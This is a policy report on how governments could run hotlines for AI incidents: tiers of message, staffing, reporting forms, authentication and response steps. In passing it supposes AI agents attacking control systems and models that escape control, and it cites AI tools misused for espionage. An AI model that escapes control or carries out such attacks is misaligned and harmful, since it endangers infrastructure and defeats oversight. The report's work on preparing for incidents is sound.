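Governments can limit the work of checking by agreeing on different kinds of message. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers that would govern when the two countries use the channel and how it works in each case. They base the tiers on a distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, makes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority.

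If the tiers follow this distinction, they would range from routine exchanges between specialists, to notification of a particular incident, to contact while both sides are dealing with one. Most of the 59 alarms in the example could then be sent as routine items for the receiver to read the next morning. Only messages that need immediate attention would have to meet the strict IAPS definition. The tiers would also cover the Medicare case, which Australia should hear about soon but not in the middle of the night.

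Gomez and colleagues have worked out a similar scheme in more detail. An assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the event and whether the event is in scope, then whether it is on the short list of immediate triggers. If it is not, the assessor considers how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, and whether it can be undone. The result is an escalation, which mobilises other countries; an alert, which informs them or asks for help; or no action.

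The researchers tried their scheme on ten documented incidents and classified five as escalations, two as alerts and three as needing no action. One alert concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database containing about 1.5 million access tokens in less than three minutes. An alert seems right for an event that had harmed nobody but could have. However, the test is small, and two of the five escalations concern overlapping Russian influence campaigns. The researchers also applied their own criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The test shows that people can use the scheme when reviewing documented cases, which is easier than using it during a live incident with incomplete information.

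### Attacks by states

The two proposals differ on attacks by governments. Elmgren and Koh would keep "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" off their channel and leave them to other mechanisms. Gomez and colleagues ignore intent, because an assessor can rarely determine it in the first hours and because the health regulations apply to deliberate and natural outbreaks alike. One of their ten incidents is a campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. They would escalate it internationally, while Elmgren and Koh would keep it off the US-China line.

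The IAPS rule is reasonable for a line between two rivals, because a few accusations of espionage could persuade either government to stop answering. But the rule is dangerous if officials apply it too early. When control systems begin to fail, the victim may suspect its rival within minutes but take months to establish the facts. If suspicion alone kept the incident off the line, the two governments would lose technical contact when a mistake would do the most harm.

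The word "clearly" in the IAPS text would allow governments to discuss an incident on the line until one of them formally attributes it to a state. They could also forbid accusations on the line altogether. A regional network has less need of the exclusion, because most of its members would be victims of an attack rather than suspects, and they would want to know what the malicious agent does regardless of who sent it.

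### Four hard cases

Ruhl gives the example of a military drone that loses contact with its swarm in disputed waters. The OECD would class this as a hazard rather than an incident, because no harm has occurred yet. It may meet the IAPS requirement of danger to life or property, but one stray drone hardly needs a large-scale response. Gomez and colleagues set military uses aside, and gave "no action" to the targeting systems that Israel reportedly used. All three tests therefore weigh against using a technical hotline, but a call is plainly worthwhile because the other navy may shoot within minutes and a short message could prevent it.

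The call should go over a military line. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels for military AI problems in the physical world. Ruhl also cites a suggestion from a US commission on AI for an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 pact that governs encounters between American and Soviet ships. Under such an agreement, the captain's superiors would not have to debate definitions before calling.

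Elmgren and Koh give the theft of model weights by non-state actors as an example of what their channel is for. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The IAPS definition includes "compromise", but the OECD wording fits theft poorly because it refers to harm from an AI system's development, use or malfunction, and theft is something done to the system.

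When a model's weights are stolen, p may be close to 100%, because the developer knows about the theft and what the model can do. B and C are less certain. No government can recall the weights, but one that has been warned can watch for the model on its own computing services and tell power companies and banks what to expect. By calling, however, the sender admits a security failure and tells its rivals that a valuable model is in circulation. An American government might also suspect that the thieves work for Beijing, in which case it would probably not call Beijing. A call is more plausible between friendly countries, or when a criminal group has already put the model on sale.

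The OECD counts a viral deepfake of a minister as an AI incident because it treats reputational harm and disinformation as possible breaches of rights. The IAPS definition normally excludes it because it doesn't endanger life or property. Gomez and colleagues look for clusters of related cases, so they would escalate the sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour. Their approach gives little help with a single video that appears an hour before a summit.

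A better test for a single deepfake is whether another government might act on it before learning that it is false. If the deepfake shows a minister announcing a mobilisation, the impersonated government should call at once, while a press release is enough for one that shows a minister insulting a neighbour. The call risks little, because the impersonated government wants the truth known. The officer should not wait for proof that AI made the video, since a forgery made with ordinary editing software would do the same damage. The contact point also cannot count on developers to notice. According to Gomez and colleagues, the Russian campaigns in their sample left no signal in any developer's systems, and were found by intelligence services, journalists and media auditors.

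The hardest case is a dangerous capability that testers find before it causes any harm. Suppose they discover that a new model can break into a type of control system that many countries use. The OECD would probably call this a serious AI hazard. It probably doesn't meet the IAPS definition, because no system has malfunctioned or been misused. Even the immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues propose apply only if a model has actually given dangerous help or escaped control.

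Some developers have promised to notify their own government about certain models. As of November 2025, Anthropic had committed to notify a US agency if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). That commitment does not cover other governments, which may be just as exposed. Elmgren and Koh report that Mythos, an Anthropic model released only to a limited group, also worried Chinese specialists in AI risk.

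C is highest here for the home government, since disclosure reveals how far its developers have come and perhaps a weapon it would like to keep. A general duty to report capabilities would therefore fail between rivals. A narrower duty might survive. When a capability threatens equipment that other countries use, the home government would tell them which equipment to protect and by when, but not how the model does it.

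## Who answers the line

When a duty officer decides to call another government, the call has to reach someone who is awake, understands the message and may answer it. Few officials meet all three conditions at three in the morning, so a contact point has to be a small team with a roster. It needs:

- someone on duty, or within reach of a phone, at every hour
- a technical evaluator who can judge whether the message makes sense and how serious it is
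- a diplomat or other official who knows which parts of the government must hear about it and can wake people there
- a language in common with the caller, or a reliable way to translate
- a deputy for each person on duty
- written authority to reply without waiting for a minister

Technical evaluators are rarely also government officials, and talks go badly when one side sends only evaluators and the other only officials. When the American and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame this mismatch for the discussion drifting into politics and trade. Governments can send different people to the next meeting, but an engineer who calls a hotline to ask which equipment an AI agent is attacking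 may lose hours if only a diplomat answers.

An officer without written authority can only promise to call back. Written authority might allow the officer to confirm receipt, say whether the same symptoms have appeared at home, ask a developer to search its records and pass on advice about protection. Ministers would keep control of admissions, accusations and anything about military systems. Chatham House recommends that governments also prepare emergency powers in advance, including powers to obtain data quickly and to restrict a system's operation temporarily, within limits set by the courts. If someone with such powers were on the same roster, the contact point could get logs that night even from a reluctant developer.

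### Four working examples

| Network | Who answers | Hours | Main known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | The State Department in Washington and the defence ministry in Moscow | Officers on duty around the clock | Officers have little discretion over what they send |
| National focal points of the International Health Regulations | An office that each country chooses, usually in its health ministry or public health institute | Reachable at all times | Many lack authority within their own government |
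| 24/7 network of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime | Mostly specialised police units | Reachable at all times | Many take more than an hour to reply |
| UN global directory for cyber incidents | Diplomatic and technical contacts that states nominate | Each state decides | Participation is voluntary, and contact details go out of date |

The nuclear centres come closest to the full list. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on them in 1987, mainly to exchange the notifications that arms control treaties require. People at both ends test the line every two hours, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). The U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes three eight-hour shifts a day, written procedures for every kind of message, and separate specialists who run the equipment. A treaty requires an officer qualified in Russian to be on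 duty at all times. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) describes a handful of officers at work in one room, two back-up sites elsewhere, and connections to Moscow by satellite and undersea cable.

These officers need little authority over what they send, because the treaties already determine it. Other agencies draft the notifications, and the officers check the format and transmit them on time. They have more freedom with incoming messages, and can phone military and intelligence agencies about an urgent one before the written translation is ready. Unusual outgoing messages have come from senior officials. On 11 September 2001, after the attack on the Pentagon had cut the military link to Moscow, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Russia that the American alert was not directed at it. AI incidents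 will seldom fit a form that diplomats agreed on years earlier, so a duty officer on an AI hotline would need more discretion than the nuclear officers have.

A message can also get lost after it arrives. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russian radar detected the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin put the country's nuclear forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice to the Russian risk reduction centre would have prevented the scare. That is plausible because the centre is part of the defence ministry, but nobody outside Russia seems to know why the original notice wasn't passed on.

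The International Health Regulations also require a contact who is reachable at all times. Each country designates an office, not a person, as its national focal point. The office sends urgent reports to the WHO and collects information from the rest of the government, including hospitals, farms and border posts. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, a committee reviewed the regulations and found that many focal points lacked the authority or resources to do this well. A focal point may learn of an outbreak on Monday and still be waiting on Thursday for a minister's permission to report it. Governments have since amended the regulations to add a national authority that coordinates how each country carries them out, but this does not necessarily let the duty officer send a message sooner.

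### What contact tests show

The Budapest Convention obliges each member to have a contact point available day and night, with trained and equipped staff, so that investigators can obtain electronic evidence before someone deletes it. The Council of Europe, which runs the network, tests it by sending every contact point a message and timing the reply. Its *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2023) and 2024 slides of the same title give these results for 68 countries:

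| Countries that had replied within | June 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 35 | 32 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 38 |
| 12 hours | 59 | 60 |
| 24 hours | 61 | 62 |
| 48 hours | 65 | 68 |
| 6 days | 68 | 68 |

In 2023 the last reply took more than three days, while in 2024 every country answered within 30 hours. But the share of countries that replied within an hour fell from 62% to 56%. In 2024, 22 countries took between one and 12 hours, which would fit offices that answer only once the working day begins, although the slides do not give local times.

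When police want a company to keep its records, a reply the next morning is often good enough, but it would be too slow if an AI agent were spreading by the hour. Suppose a government has to warn five neighbours, and each has a 56% chance of replying within an hour, independently of the others. On average, about three would reply in that time, and the chance that all five would is only about 5%.

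Fewer figures are available for the UN directory. It opened in May 2024, and Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) reports that more than 120 countries had nominated contacts by October 2025, which leaves out roughly 70 UN members. An earlier Digital Watch summary counts 116 countries and nearly 300 contacts, or about 2.6 per country. That is enough for a diplomat, an engineer and sometimes a deputy, but too few for a duty roster unless some entries are offices with several staff. A UN official described a December 2024 test as successful, but response times would be more informative.

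A perfect score on a "ping" test would prove only that somebody reads the messages. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes these tests as a measure of how long a contact takes to respond, and advises the bodies that run directories to ask regularly for new contact details. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, held in July 2026, Argentina's delegate argued that the directory's success would depend on more than these tests, because states must also trust it enough to use it in earnest. An AI hotline could use a harder test, in which the organisers send a technical question at a random hour, sometimes on a public holiday, and measure how long each country takes to give a useful answer.

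### The cost of one seat

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them after weekends, holidays, leave and training. To keep one seat occupied at all times, a government therefore needs

8,760 / 1,700 ≈ 5.2 people.

A technical seat and a diplomatic seat together need 10.3 employees. If officers overlap for half an hour at each of three daily handovers, the total rises to almost 11. At an assumed $100,000 per employee, including overheads, the two seats would cost about $1.1 million a year.

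Covering several languages can require more staff. In 2020 the American nuclear centre worked in six languages, according to the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. A bill in the House of Representatives, summarised in Congress Docket's *To establish a National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, would require the centre to have a linguist proficient in both Mandarin and Russian on duty at all times. If it could not find five people with both languages to cover the shifts, it would need ten. By late 2023 the centre was experimenting with machine translation in case it could not staff every language it needed. Software can now translate most written messages, but two officers clearing up a misunderstanding by phone are still better off with a language they both speak.

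A large country can easily afford all this, but the staff would have little to do. In the earlier example, a network produced 59 alarms a year, and a duty officer needed about an hour to check each one. The checks would fill 0.7% of the year, and an officer with no other duties would spend the rest of the time waiting. People who wait that long forget procedures and lose their skills. The American nuclear centre avoids this problem by serving 13 treaties and agreements and more than 50 foreign partners from the same room.

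Most governments would do better to run the AI line from an office that is already staffed around the clock. Ghana's delegate told the United Nations, for example, that the country's national CERT takes public reports of cyber incidents at all hours. The officer on duty there can acknowledge a message and follow a checklist, while the AI evaluator and the diplomat can be on call at home.

### What small states can do

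Eleven people may be more than a small country has for all its cyber diplomacy and incident response. At the July session, Vanuatu's delegate listed the channels such a country already has to run: the UN directory, a second 24-hour network under the new UN cybercrime convention, links between CERTs, and regional arrangements. The delegate said these operate "often through the same handful of officials". Australia's delegate asked other states not to overwhelm small contact points with requests.

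The Council of Europe's *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024) records a recommendation that countries that belong to several contact networks assign the same staff to all of them. This leaves fewer numbers to keep up to date and reduces the risk that two offices give different answers, but in a serious incident the same two or three people would have to answer every channel at once. An AI hotline with its own directory, forms and exercises would make this worse, so for small states it should be an extra function of a contact point they already have.

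An on-call roster is the cheapest way to staff the line outside office hours. Office hours account for about 2,000 hours a year, which leaves 6,760 hours, or 77% of the year, to people at home with a phone. Each person is on call for 13 weeks a year on a roster of four and 26 weeks on a roster of two, which fails when one of them resigns. Having a deputy makes a missed call much less likely. If each person misses one call in ten for unrelated reasons, both will miss only one in a hundred. The reasons are often related, though, because a cyclone or a national holiday affects everyone on the roster.

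Several countries could also share a regional desk. Ten states that pooled the two seats would each pay for only about one person, and together they could afford evaluators whom none of them could hire alone. The desk's staff could receive a warning, check it, translate it and phone the countries affected. However, they would not know which power company in Tonga uses the affected equipment, and they could not promise anything on Tonga's behalf. Members might also hesitate to let foreign staff see the weaknesses of their systems. Each capital would therefore still need someone on call, but that person would get fewer calls, and the desk's staff would already have checked them.

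Richer neighbours can help with training. Officials from five Pacific countries practised with the Budapest network in Fiji in August 2025, with help from Serbia's contact point, according to the Council of Europe's 2025 slides on the network. But this support depends on donors. The Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) warned in June that financing for the project behind much of the committee's work would run out by January 2027. A regional desk that relied on similar grants could close after its members had come to depend on it.

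### Choosing the host

| Host | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| CERT | Takes urgent technical calls already and knows its counterparts abroad | May have no one who can evaluate an AI model |
| AI safety institute | Has evaluators and often works with developers | Is usually a research body, with no night shift and little authority in a crisis |
| Foreign ministry | Can speak for the government to other governments | Has few technical staff, and may not pass messages on |
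| Defence ministry | Has people on duty at all hours and controls military systems | Other governments and developers may fear how it will use their reports |

The Budapest network suggests that the host should be close to whoever has the power to act. In November 2025, 68 of its 81 members with contact points had one in the police and only three had one in a cybersecurity agency, because the network exists to secure evidence for criminal cases. Chile put its contact point in the public prosecutor's office, which leads investigations and can ask internet companies to preserve data. For an AI hotline, the equivalent power is access to developers' records and to the operators of threatened systems. The police have some of that power but would be a poor host, because developers that fear prosecution would be slower to report to them.

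No host on the list has everything a hotline needs, so most countries would need to pair two. A CERT with an AI safety institute on call would suit a regional network of specialists. Chatham House would also place institute staff close to the centres of political power, which would partly make up for their lack of authority. Between rivals, where a careless phrase can cause a diplomatic incident, the foreign ministry has a stronger claim to lead. Karson and Koh suggest this arrangement for Washington, with a technical agency in support. They point out that the American nuclear centre has a State Department director and a serving military officer as deputy, and that an AI centre could have a diplomat as director and an evaluator as deputy.

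They also argue for civilian hosts in general, saying that political quarrels disrupt military contacts more easily. The record is less clear. By their own account, two of China's best-known failures to answer, in 1999 and 2001, were on the Beijing-Washington hotline, which is not a military line. The Russian nuclear centre, which belongs to a defence ministry, was still answering in late 2023.

A better reason for a civilian agency to host the line is that a warning about an unrepaired flaw is also useful to armed forces that break into foreign networks. A government that has to send such a warning to a defence ministry will leave out the details or not send it at all. Hospitals, power companies and AI developers are also more likely to have worked with a civilian agency, and the contact point will need their help within the hour.

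If an incident involves weapons, however, as with Ruhl's stray drone, a civilian officer would have to find the right commander first, and the message could get lost between two ministries, as happened with the Norwegian rocket. The military line that Godek and Elmgren propose for such calls avoids that step, but it also needs people on duty. The existing defence line between Washington and Beijing requires 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Karson and Koh, and by then the other navy may have opened fire. Each country's civilian and military duty rooms should also be able to reach each other directly, so that either can pass on an urgent message when the other's line is down, as the State Department did for the Pentagon in 2001.

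## What is sent, and how the receiver knows it is real

Suppose the duty officer in country A decides to warn country B about the AI agent that is breaking into a power company's control systems. The officer has to write a message that a stranger in B can understand and act on, and the stranger has to be sure it came from A. Washington and Moscow faced both problems in 1963, and several of their solutions would still suit a technical hotline.

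### Why the first hotline carried text

The Moscow-Washington hotline, which opened on 30 August 1963, connected teleprinters, machines that type out text as it arrives over a wire, and not the red telephones seen in films. The first proposals were for a telephone, but officials feared that talking would lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). A leader who reads a message can consult advisers before answering. A voice is also easy to misread, and the Los Angeles Times' *Hot Line* (1985) gives the example of a leader whose heartburn might sound warlike. Calls would also have been hard to secure. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a history on the blog Electrospaces, strong encryption for speech hardly existed in the 1960s, and the better methods of the 1970s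 were national secrets that neither side could share.

The teleprinters typed 66 words a minute, which was fast enough for short messages. In the Six-Day War of 1967, Soviet messages averaged 99 words in Russian and American ones 167 words in English, so a typical message took one and a half to two and a half minutes to send. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A teleprinter would have typed it in about 45 minutes, although people would still have needed time to translate it and agree on a reply.

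Each government wrote in its own language and left the translation to the receiver, to preserve the nuances of the original. The American officer on duty first translated the message at sight to decide whether to phone the president immediately, then wrote a rough translation, and later prepared an official one with the State Department. An AI hotline could use the same stages, because the first translation only has to be good enough to decide whom to alert. But the receiver's translator can also make mistakes. Glenn Nordin, who translated for the line from 1963 to 1966, says in *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians* (Vergun, 2013) that a message "can shift with the translator's biases".

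The operators tested the line every hour, Washington on the even hours and Moscow on the odd ones. They avoided politics and often chose difficult texts, which tested the translators as well as the equipment. The Pentagon sent the rules of golf, which the Soviets did not play, and Moscow sent an account of Russian hairstyles in the 17th century. In the first test, in 1963, Moscow sent a description of the sunset over the city, which the Americans could not decipher until technicians at both ends had adjusted their machines, according to *In Case of Emergency the Washington-Moscow Hotline Turns 50*.

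The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. In 1983, Cryptolog, an internal journal of the US National Security Agency, listed the accidents that had interrupted the cable: a fire in a Baltimore manhole, a fishing trawler, a bulldozer in Copenhagen and a Finnish farmer's tractor. The radio link took over each time. Satellites replaced the main cable in 1978, and the new system was out of action for only 35 minutes in 1983. The two governments later added fax machines, which could send maps and charts, and have used email since 2008.

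### What the message should contain

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, contains the nearest thing to a standard form for reporting AI incidents. The form has 29 items, chosen from 88 in four existing databases and frameworks. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

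This form is meant to help policymakers compare incidents and learn from them, but a duty officer has to act on one. The table compares the form with nine fields that a notification needs. The entries show what A might write to B. The incident, the model and the message are invented.

| Field | Invented example | On the OECD form |
|---|---|---|
| Time | We first saw the agent on 3 March at 01:40 UTC. | Optional, date only |
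| System and version | It runs on Model X, version 3.1, through the developer's paid service. | Optional |
| What was observed | It logged in to controllers at two substations with factory passwords and changed their settings. Nobody has lost power. | Mandatory |
| Systems affected | Type K controllers with firmware 7.2 or older. Power companies in your country use them. | Optional, in general terms |
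| Confidence | High that an AI agent made the changes; low that it is seeking the same controllers abroad. | No field |
| Containment so far | We disconnected both substations from the internet at 02:10 UTC. The developer has blocked one account. | Optional |
| What is unknown | Who runs the agent, and whether it has other accounts. | No field |
| Request | Please check these controllers for logins from the attached addresses and reply by 05:00 UTC, even if you find nothing. | No field |
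| Next update | 05:30 UTC, with or without news. | No field |

The entries total about 125 words, between the Soviet and American averages of 1967. All times are in UTC, the world's reference time, because local dates cause confusion, as they did in the Medicare case.

The four fields the OECD form lacks are the ones B's officer needs most. A single rating of "medium" confidence would hide that A is sure about what happened at home but is guessing about the danger abroad. A list of unknowns keeps B from taking silence as good news. Without a clear request, B may do nothing or far too much, and without a time for the next update, B's officers will keep phoning A's engineers while those engineers are trying to stop the agent. Perset and colleagues allow others to adapt the form, so a hotline could add these fields, and it should also drop the requirement to attach supporting material to a first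 notice, since collecting that material takes time.

The OECD form suits a hotline because many of its fields offer fixed options. Governments can agree on translations of "serious hazard" or "contributing factor" in advance, and officers can pick from a list. Firmware numbers and network addresses need no translation. Most mistakes will come from free text. The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a Chinese report of a safety problem could reach an American officer as a report of an attack. "Contained" is risky even in English, because it may mean that the agent has stopped or only that it has not spread. A's officer avoided the word by writing what the engineers had done and when. The original text should always accompany a translation so that a second translator can check the translation.

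### Who may read it, and what to leave out

B's contact point will want to pass the warning to power companies, but A may not want everyone to read it. Incident response teams handle this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that tell the recipient how far information may travel. FIRST, the global network of such teams, published the current version in 2022:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
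- TLP:AMBER allows recipients to inform people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT keeps the information inside the recipient's organisation.
- TLP:GREEN allows recipients to share it within their wider community, but not with the public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, teams may translate a message but not its label, so an officer can recognise TLP:RED in any language. The *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, explains that the stricter form of AMBER was new in 2022. That form would be the wrong choice here, because B's CERT could not tell the power companies anything. Ordinary AMBER would let the CERT warn them, provided the two countries agree that the companies count as its clients. A could also split the warning, using AMBER for the form, GREEN for a one-line instruction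 to disconnect type K controllers, and RED for technical details meant for a few named analysts.

A label is only a request, so a recipient can still forward the message. Domestic politics can also override it. Australia's government tabled OpenAI's emails in parliament about ten weeks after the first one arrived. If A's message leaked while the agent was still active, the attacker would learn which controllers were open and which account the developer had found. A's officers would probably write less next time. The safest way to protect a secret is therefore to leave it out, and the receiver has little use for much of what governments and developers most want to protect.

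B never needs a model's weights to defend itself. If someone has stolen them, A can send digital fingerprints of the files, which are short codes computed from the files that can't be used to reconstruct them. Cloud companies can then search for matching copies, although a thief who changes a file slightly will escape the search. A can also withhold trade secrets, such as how the developer trained the model. The OECD form has an optional field for the steps to reproduce the incident, but A's officer should leave it blank because an attacker could follow them.

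Intelligence sources are harder to protect without weakening the message. If A discovered the agent by spying on someone's network, it can send the addresses the agent used without explaining how it got them, but B then has less reason to believe A. The best substitute for a source is a fact B can check on its own equipment. If B's engineers find logins from the listed addresses, they no longer need to know how A got the list.

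### Proving who sent it

B's officer now has a clear message, but it could be forged. The two governments can guard against this with keys exchanged in advance, digital signatures, call-backs and a second channel.

The 1963 line depended on the first of these. Each government punched random characters onto rolls of paper tape, and its embassy delivered copies to the other side's terminal, as the agreement required (FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963) reproduces the text). A machine combined each character of a message with one from the tape, and an identical tape at the other end reversed the process. In binary, the rule is to write 1 where the message and the key differ and 0 where they match:

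message 1011 + key 0110 → 1101 sent

1101 received + key 0110 → 1011 message

The machines were commercial models from Norway that cost about $1,000, so neither government had to reveal its own secret methods. The rolls of tape had a stamp on the side. Anyone who unrolled the tape to copy it could not rewind it with quite the same tension, so the stamp would look distorted, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History* calendar (2024).

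Nobody can break such a code if the operators keep the tapes secret and never use one twice. But the key has to be as long as the message, so a one-megabyte log file uses up a megabyte of key. The cryptographer Schneier, in *The History of One-Time Pads and the Origins of SIGABA*, calls the method "theoretically unbreakable, but practically very weak". It also doesn't protect a message from changes. If someone on the route changes 1101 to 1100, the receiver will read 1010 instead of 1011 and may never notice.

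A digital signature solves that problem. A's contact point has a private key, which never leaves its equipment, and a matching public key, which it hands to the other members in person. A's software computes the signature from the private key and the exact text. B's software checks it with A's public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed a single character. The signed text should include a message number and the time, or an attacker could resend an old but genuine alarm. Signatures also make it easier to add members. If every pair among ten countries shared a separate secret key, they would need 45 keys (10 × 9 / 2), but with signatures each country can bring one public key to a single meeting.

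If a thief copies A's private key, however, forged messages will pass the check, and if A's officer loses the key, A can't sign real ones. The members therefore need a quick way to cancel a key, and they need to exchange spares beforehand, perhaps in a sealed envelope at each embassy. If a message fails the check, B's officer should treat it as unverified and call A rather than discard it, because an expired key is a more likely explanation than an attack.

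For a call-back, the officer dials the number in the hotline's directory, never one given in the message. A's officer confirms the message number and repeats the request. This check fails if the directory is out of date or if an attacker controls A's phones. The Pentagon used a similar check before sending a message to Moscow. The officer in charge locked the door and phoned the White House to confirm that the message was genuine. A presidential directive of 1985 also required two people at every American terminal, so that nobody could release a message by mistake.

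B's officer should not rely on recognising the voice. Software can clone one from a short recording, and officials who speak at conferences leave hours of recordings online. Video is no safer. In the $25.6 million fraud that Wei and Heim mention, an employee in Hong Kong paid after a video call on which the finance chief and the other colleagues were fakes. The network's dependence on personal relationships adds to the risk, because an officer is more likely to relax on hearing a colleague from last year's joint test. Even that colleague should have to give a code that the two contact points agreed on in person.

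For the most serious messages, B should also ask for confirmation through a second channel, such as A's embassy in B's capital, so that a forger would have to control both. The channels must not share equipment, because a single break-in at A's foreign ministry could otherwise compromise its email, its phones and its link to the embassy.

These checks take very different amounts of time. Software verifies a signature in less than a second, a call-back takes a few minutes, and finding a diplomat at night may take half an hour. B can start to act before it has finished all of them. A valid signature is enough reason to search the controllers' logs, but B should wait for the call-back before it disconnects a substation.

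B's officer then sends a signed acknowledgement with the message number, the time it arrived and the name of the person now responsible. It should also restate A's request in B's own words. If A asked for something else and B writes that it will check the substations for power cuts, A can see at once that the translation went wrong. An acknowledgement does not mean B accepts A's assessment.

### Real messages that are false

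A genuine message can still be untrue. On 12 May 1967 the Soviet leadership warned Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. The warning was false, but Egypt had no reason to doubt that it came from Moscow. Two days later President Nasser began moving forces into Sinai, and war broke out in June. Simon and Simon regard the warning as the start of the acute crisis, although historians still disagree about what Moscow intended. The warning was not sent over a hotline, but Miller (2020) points out in *Nuclear Hotlines* that a government could use one to deceive or provoke in the same way. A sender can also be honestly mistaken. During the war, the Soviet premier complained over the hotline that President Johnson's information about an Israeli halt in Syria "is not borne out".

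A third party with a stolen key might try to provoke B by sending a signed message claiming that country C's armed forces released the agent. A notification has no field for a culprit, so the accusation should make B's officer suspicious. A cleverer forger would fill in the form correctly and ask B to switch off its own power stations.

Members could agree not to take a drastic step because of a message alone, and to look first for evidence on their own systems. In the invented case, B's engineers would search for logins from the listed addresses. If the alarm is forged, they will find nothing and lose about an hour. But they will also find nothing if the alarm is real and the agent has not reached B yet, which is when a warning is most valuable. If the search finds nothing, B should therefore still take precautions that are easy to reverse, such as changing the factory passwords, while it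 waits for A's next update.

### When ordinary networks fail

Every check described so far assumes that the phones or the internet still work. An AI incident that damaged telecommunications would make these checks impossible just when governments needed to talk. Nuclear planners have long worried about the same problem. Miller cites a 1991 warning by the strategist Desmond Ball that the Washington-Moscow hotline would not survive a nuclear exchange.

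The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has designed a system called CATALINK for that situation. It would let the leaders of nuclear-armed states exchange text after ordinary networks had failed. The idea came out of meetings at Stanford in 2019, and the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) described an early version. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* divides the system into three parts:

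- The Puck is a simple device on which a leader or an official writes a message.
- The Broker chooses a route through whatever networks are available.
- The ROCCS (Resilient Omni Frequency Crisis Communications System) is a permanently active mesh network that uses several wavelengths. In a mesh, stations pass messages along by many possible routes, so the loss of one need not cut the connection.

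The designers expect a message to arrive within minutes. Two leaders would have to exchange keys in person before using the system, so connecting all nine nuclear-armed states with one another would take 36 exchanges. Each state would build its own devices from the public design, with parts from suppliers it trusts. The designers keep the code very short so that every government's experts can read all of it.

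CATALINK's software has exchanged a few messages but is a long way from a finished product, according to the project's public code repository (n2vi, *hotline*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (May 2026) treats adoption by nuclear-armed states as a future step and invites more governments to support the project. The Swiss and German foreign ministries have promised support through 2027.

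A technical hotline for AI could not simply join CATALINK. Its designers want to reserve it for heads of government and their designated successors, because any doubt about who speaks for a country would defeat its purpose. But the licence lets anyone reuse the code, so a group of CERTs could build their own version. That version would easily carry A's 125 words, but probably not the log files B's analysts would ask for next.

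Most countries could start with a much cheaper system, such as a satellite phone in each duty room, a printed list of numbers and a regular test. Whatever they choose has to be easy to use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) found that many secure lines are so archaic that senior leaders text each other on commercial messaging apps instead. Duty officers with an awkward terminal would be tempted to do the same, and messages sent that way would lack the hotline's signatures.

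## What happens after the message, and whether it comes in time

Country A's warning about the substation controllers has reached country B, and B's officer believes it, but the warning protects nothing unless someone acts on it. The Frontier Model Forum cautions in a May 2026 issue brief that an institution able to receive reports may still be unable to act on them. It expects the affected developer's own staff to lead most responses, so B's government has to know which companies to contact and what to ask of them.

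### From acknowledgement to review

Suppose A's message, with its list of suspect addresses and its request for a reply by 05:00 UTC, arrives at 02:40. B's next steps might look like this:

| Step | What B does | Whom B needs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Confirms receipt and restates the request | Nobody else | 02:50 |
| Check | Searches for the listed addresses | Its own CERT for government networks, power companies for theirs | 03:00 to 04:45 |
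| Warn | Tells every operator of type K controllers what to look for | Operators' night-time numbers | By 03:15 |
| Contain | Changes factory passwords, blocks addresses, disconnects controllers that show the logins | Power companies, telecoms operators, cloud providers, the developer | From 03:15 |
| Report back | Tells A what it searched and what it found | Nobody else | By 05:00 |
| Close and review | Lifts its precautions and compares records with A | Everyone who took part | Days or weeks later |

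The steps overlap. B should warn the power companies before it has finished checking, because they have to do most of the checking themselves.

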